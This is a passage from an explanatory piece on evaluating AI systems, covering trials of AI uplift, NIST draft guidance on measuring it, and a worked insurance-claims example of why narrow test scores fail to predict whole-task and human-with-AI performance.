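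The same problem now affects trials far from software. Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, notes that randomised trials of AI are multiplying, but the technology is changing so quickly and spreading so widely that lasting, general results are hard to obtain. As more people use AI by habit, fewer will agree to join a control group without it. A tool's successor may also come out before the trial ends.

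NIST published its draft guidance on uplift, the difference that AI makes to what people achieve, on 24 November 2026 as SP 2400-801, with comments open until 22 February. As a measurand, uplift needs more detail than a benchmark score, because it has two conditions to define and a population of people. Invented results for one task show why:

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
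|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Experts | 80% | 84% | 4 points |

If the model alone succeeds 65% of the time, that figure matches neither uplift. The novices do slightly worse with the model than it does by itself, and they might be overruling it when it is right. Anyone who reports "the uplift" has to specify the people, their training, the time allowed and what they could use in the condition without AI. A web search that includes AI summaries would make it hard to keep that condition free of AI. A security agency might care most about novices, since a large gain there means more people could carry out a dangerous task, while an engineering firm with experienced staff would look at the 4-point gain.

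NIST's ARIA pilot also used human testers, but it scored the application's behaviour, and its scores don't show how much better or worse people would have done without the application. An uplift trial measures that difference for one group and one task. The uplift can be large even when the model's benchmark scores are modest, if the model supplies what people lack, and it can be small even when the scores are excellent.

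### Which losses more tests can repair

A tester can often separate the three kinds of loss by adding one piece at a time. Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle travel claims. In narrow tests, a model reads the documents correctly 95% of the time and applies the policy's rules correctly 90% of the time, which predicts that it will settle about 86% of claims correctly. On a sample of whole claims, it settles 60% correctly.

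Looking through the failures, the insurer finds that half of all claims lack a receipt, and that no test covered asking the customer for one. A new test shows that the model does this properly 80% of the time. The prediction falls to

0.95 × 0.90 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 77%.

The untested skill explains about nine of the missing 26 points. The other 17 come from interactions between the steps, or from further skills that nobody has identified. The insurer then runs a trial with its staff, who settle 91% of claims correctly without the model and 88% with it, a drop that none of the earlier figures predicted. The staff may approve decisions too readily when the model states them confidently.

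Adding narrow tests can make up for the loss from untested skills, provided someone notices which skills are missing. The general scales help because a tester can rate the insurer's claims on all 18 rubrics and see which demands the existing tests barely cover. The scales don't cover demands that have no rubric, which is one reason to try a sample of whole tasks even when the narrow results look complete.

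Measuring interactions requires tests that combine skills or extend the chain. Eighteen abilities form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three, before counting levels of difficulty, so nobody can test every combination. A tester has to choose combinations that occur in the intended work, or find a regularity that predicts the rest, as pⁿ does when errors are independent. The results on new benchmarks suggest that such regularities exist for written questions. For projects that last days, it is better for now to test samples of whole projects and use the narrow tests to work out why some failed.

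Adding test items doesn't capture the effects of the setting, because questions put to the model alone can't show how an insurer's staff respond to it. The insurer could reduce these effects, for example by requiring staff to record their own decision before they see the model's, but it would need a second trial to learn whether that worked. It would also have to repeat the trial after a major change of model or staff, and another insurer could rely on the result only if its claims, staff and working methods were similar enough.
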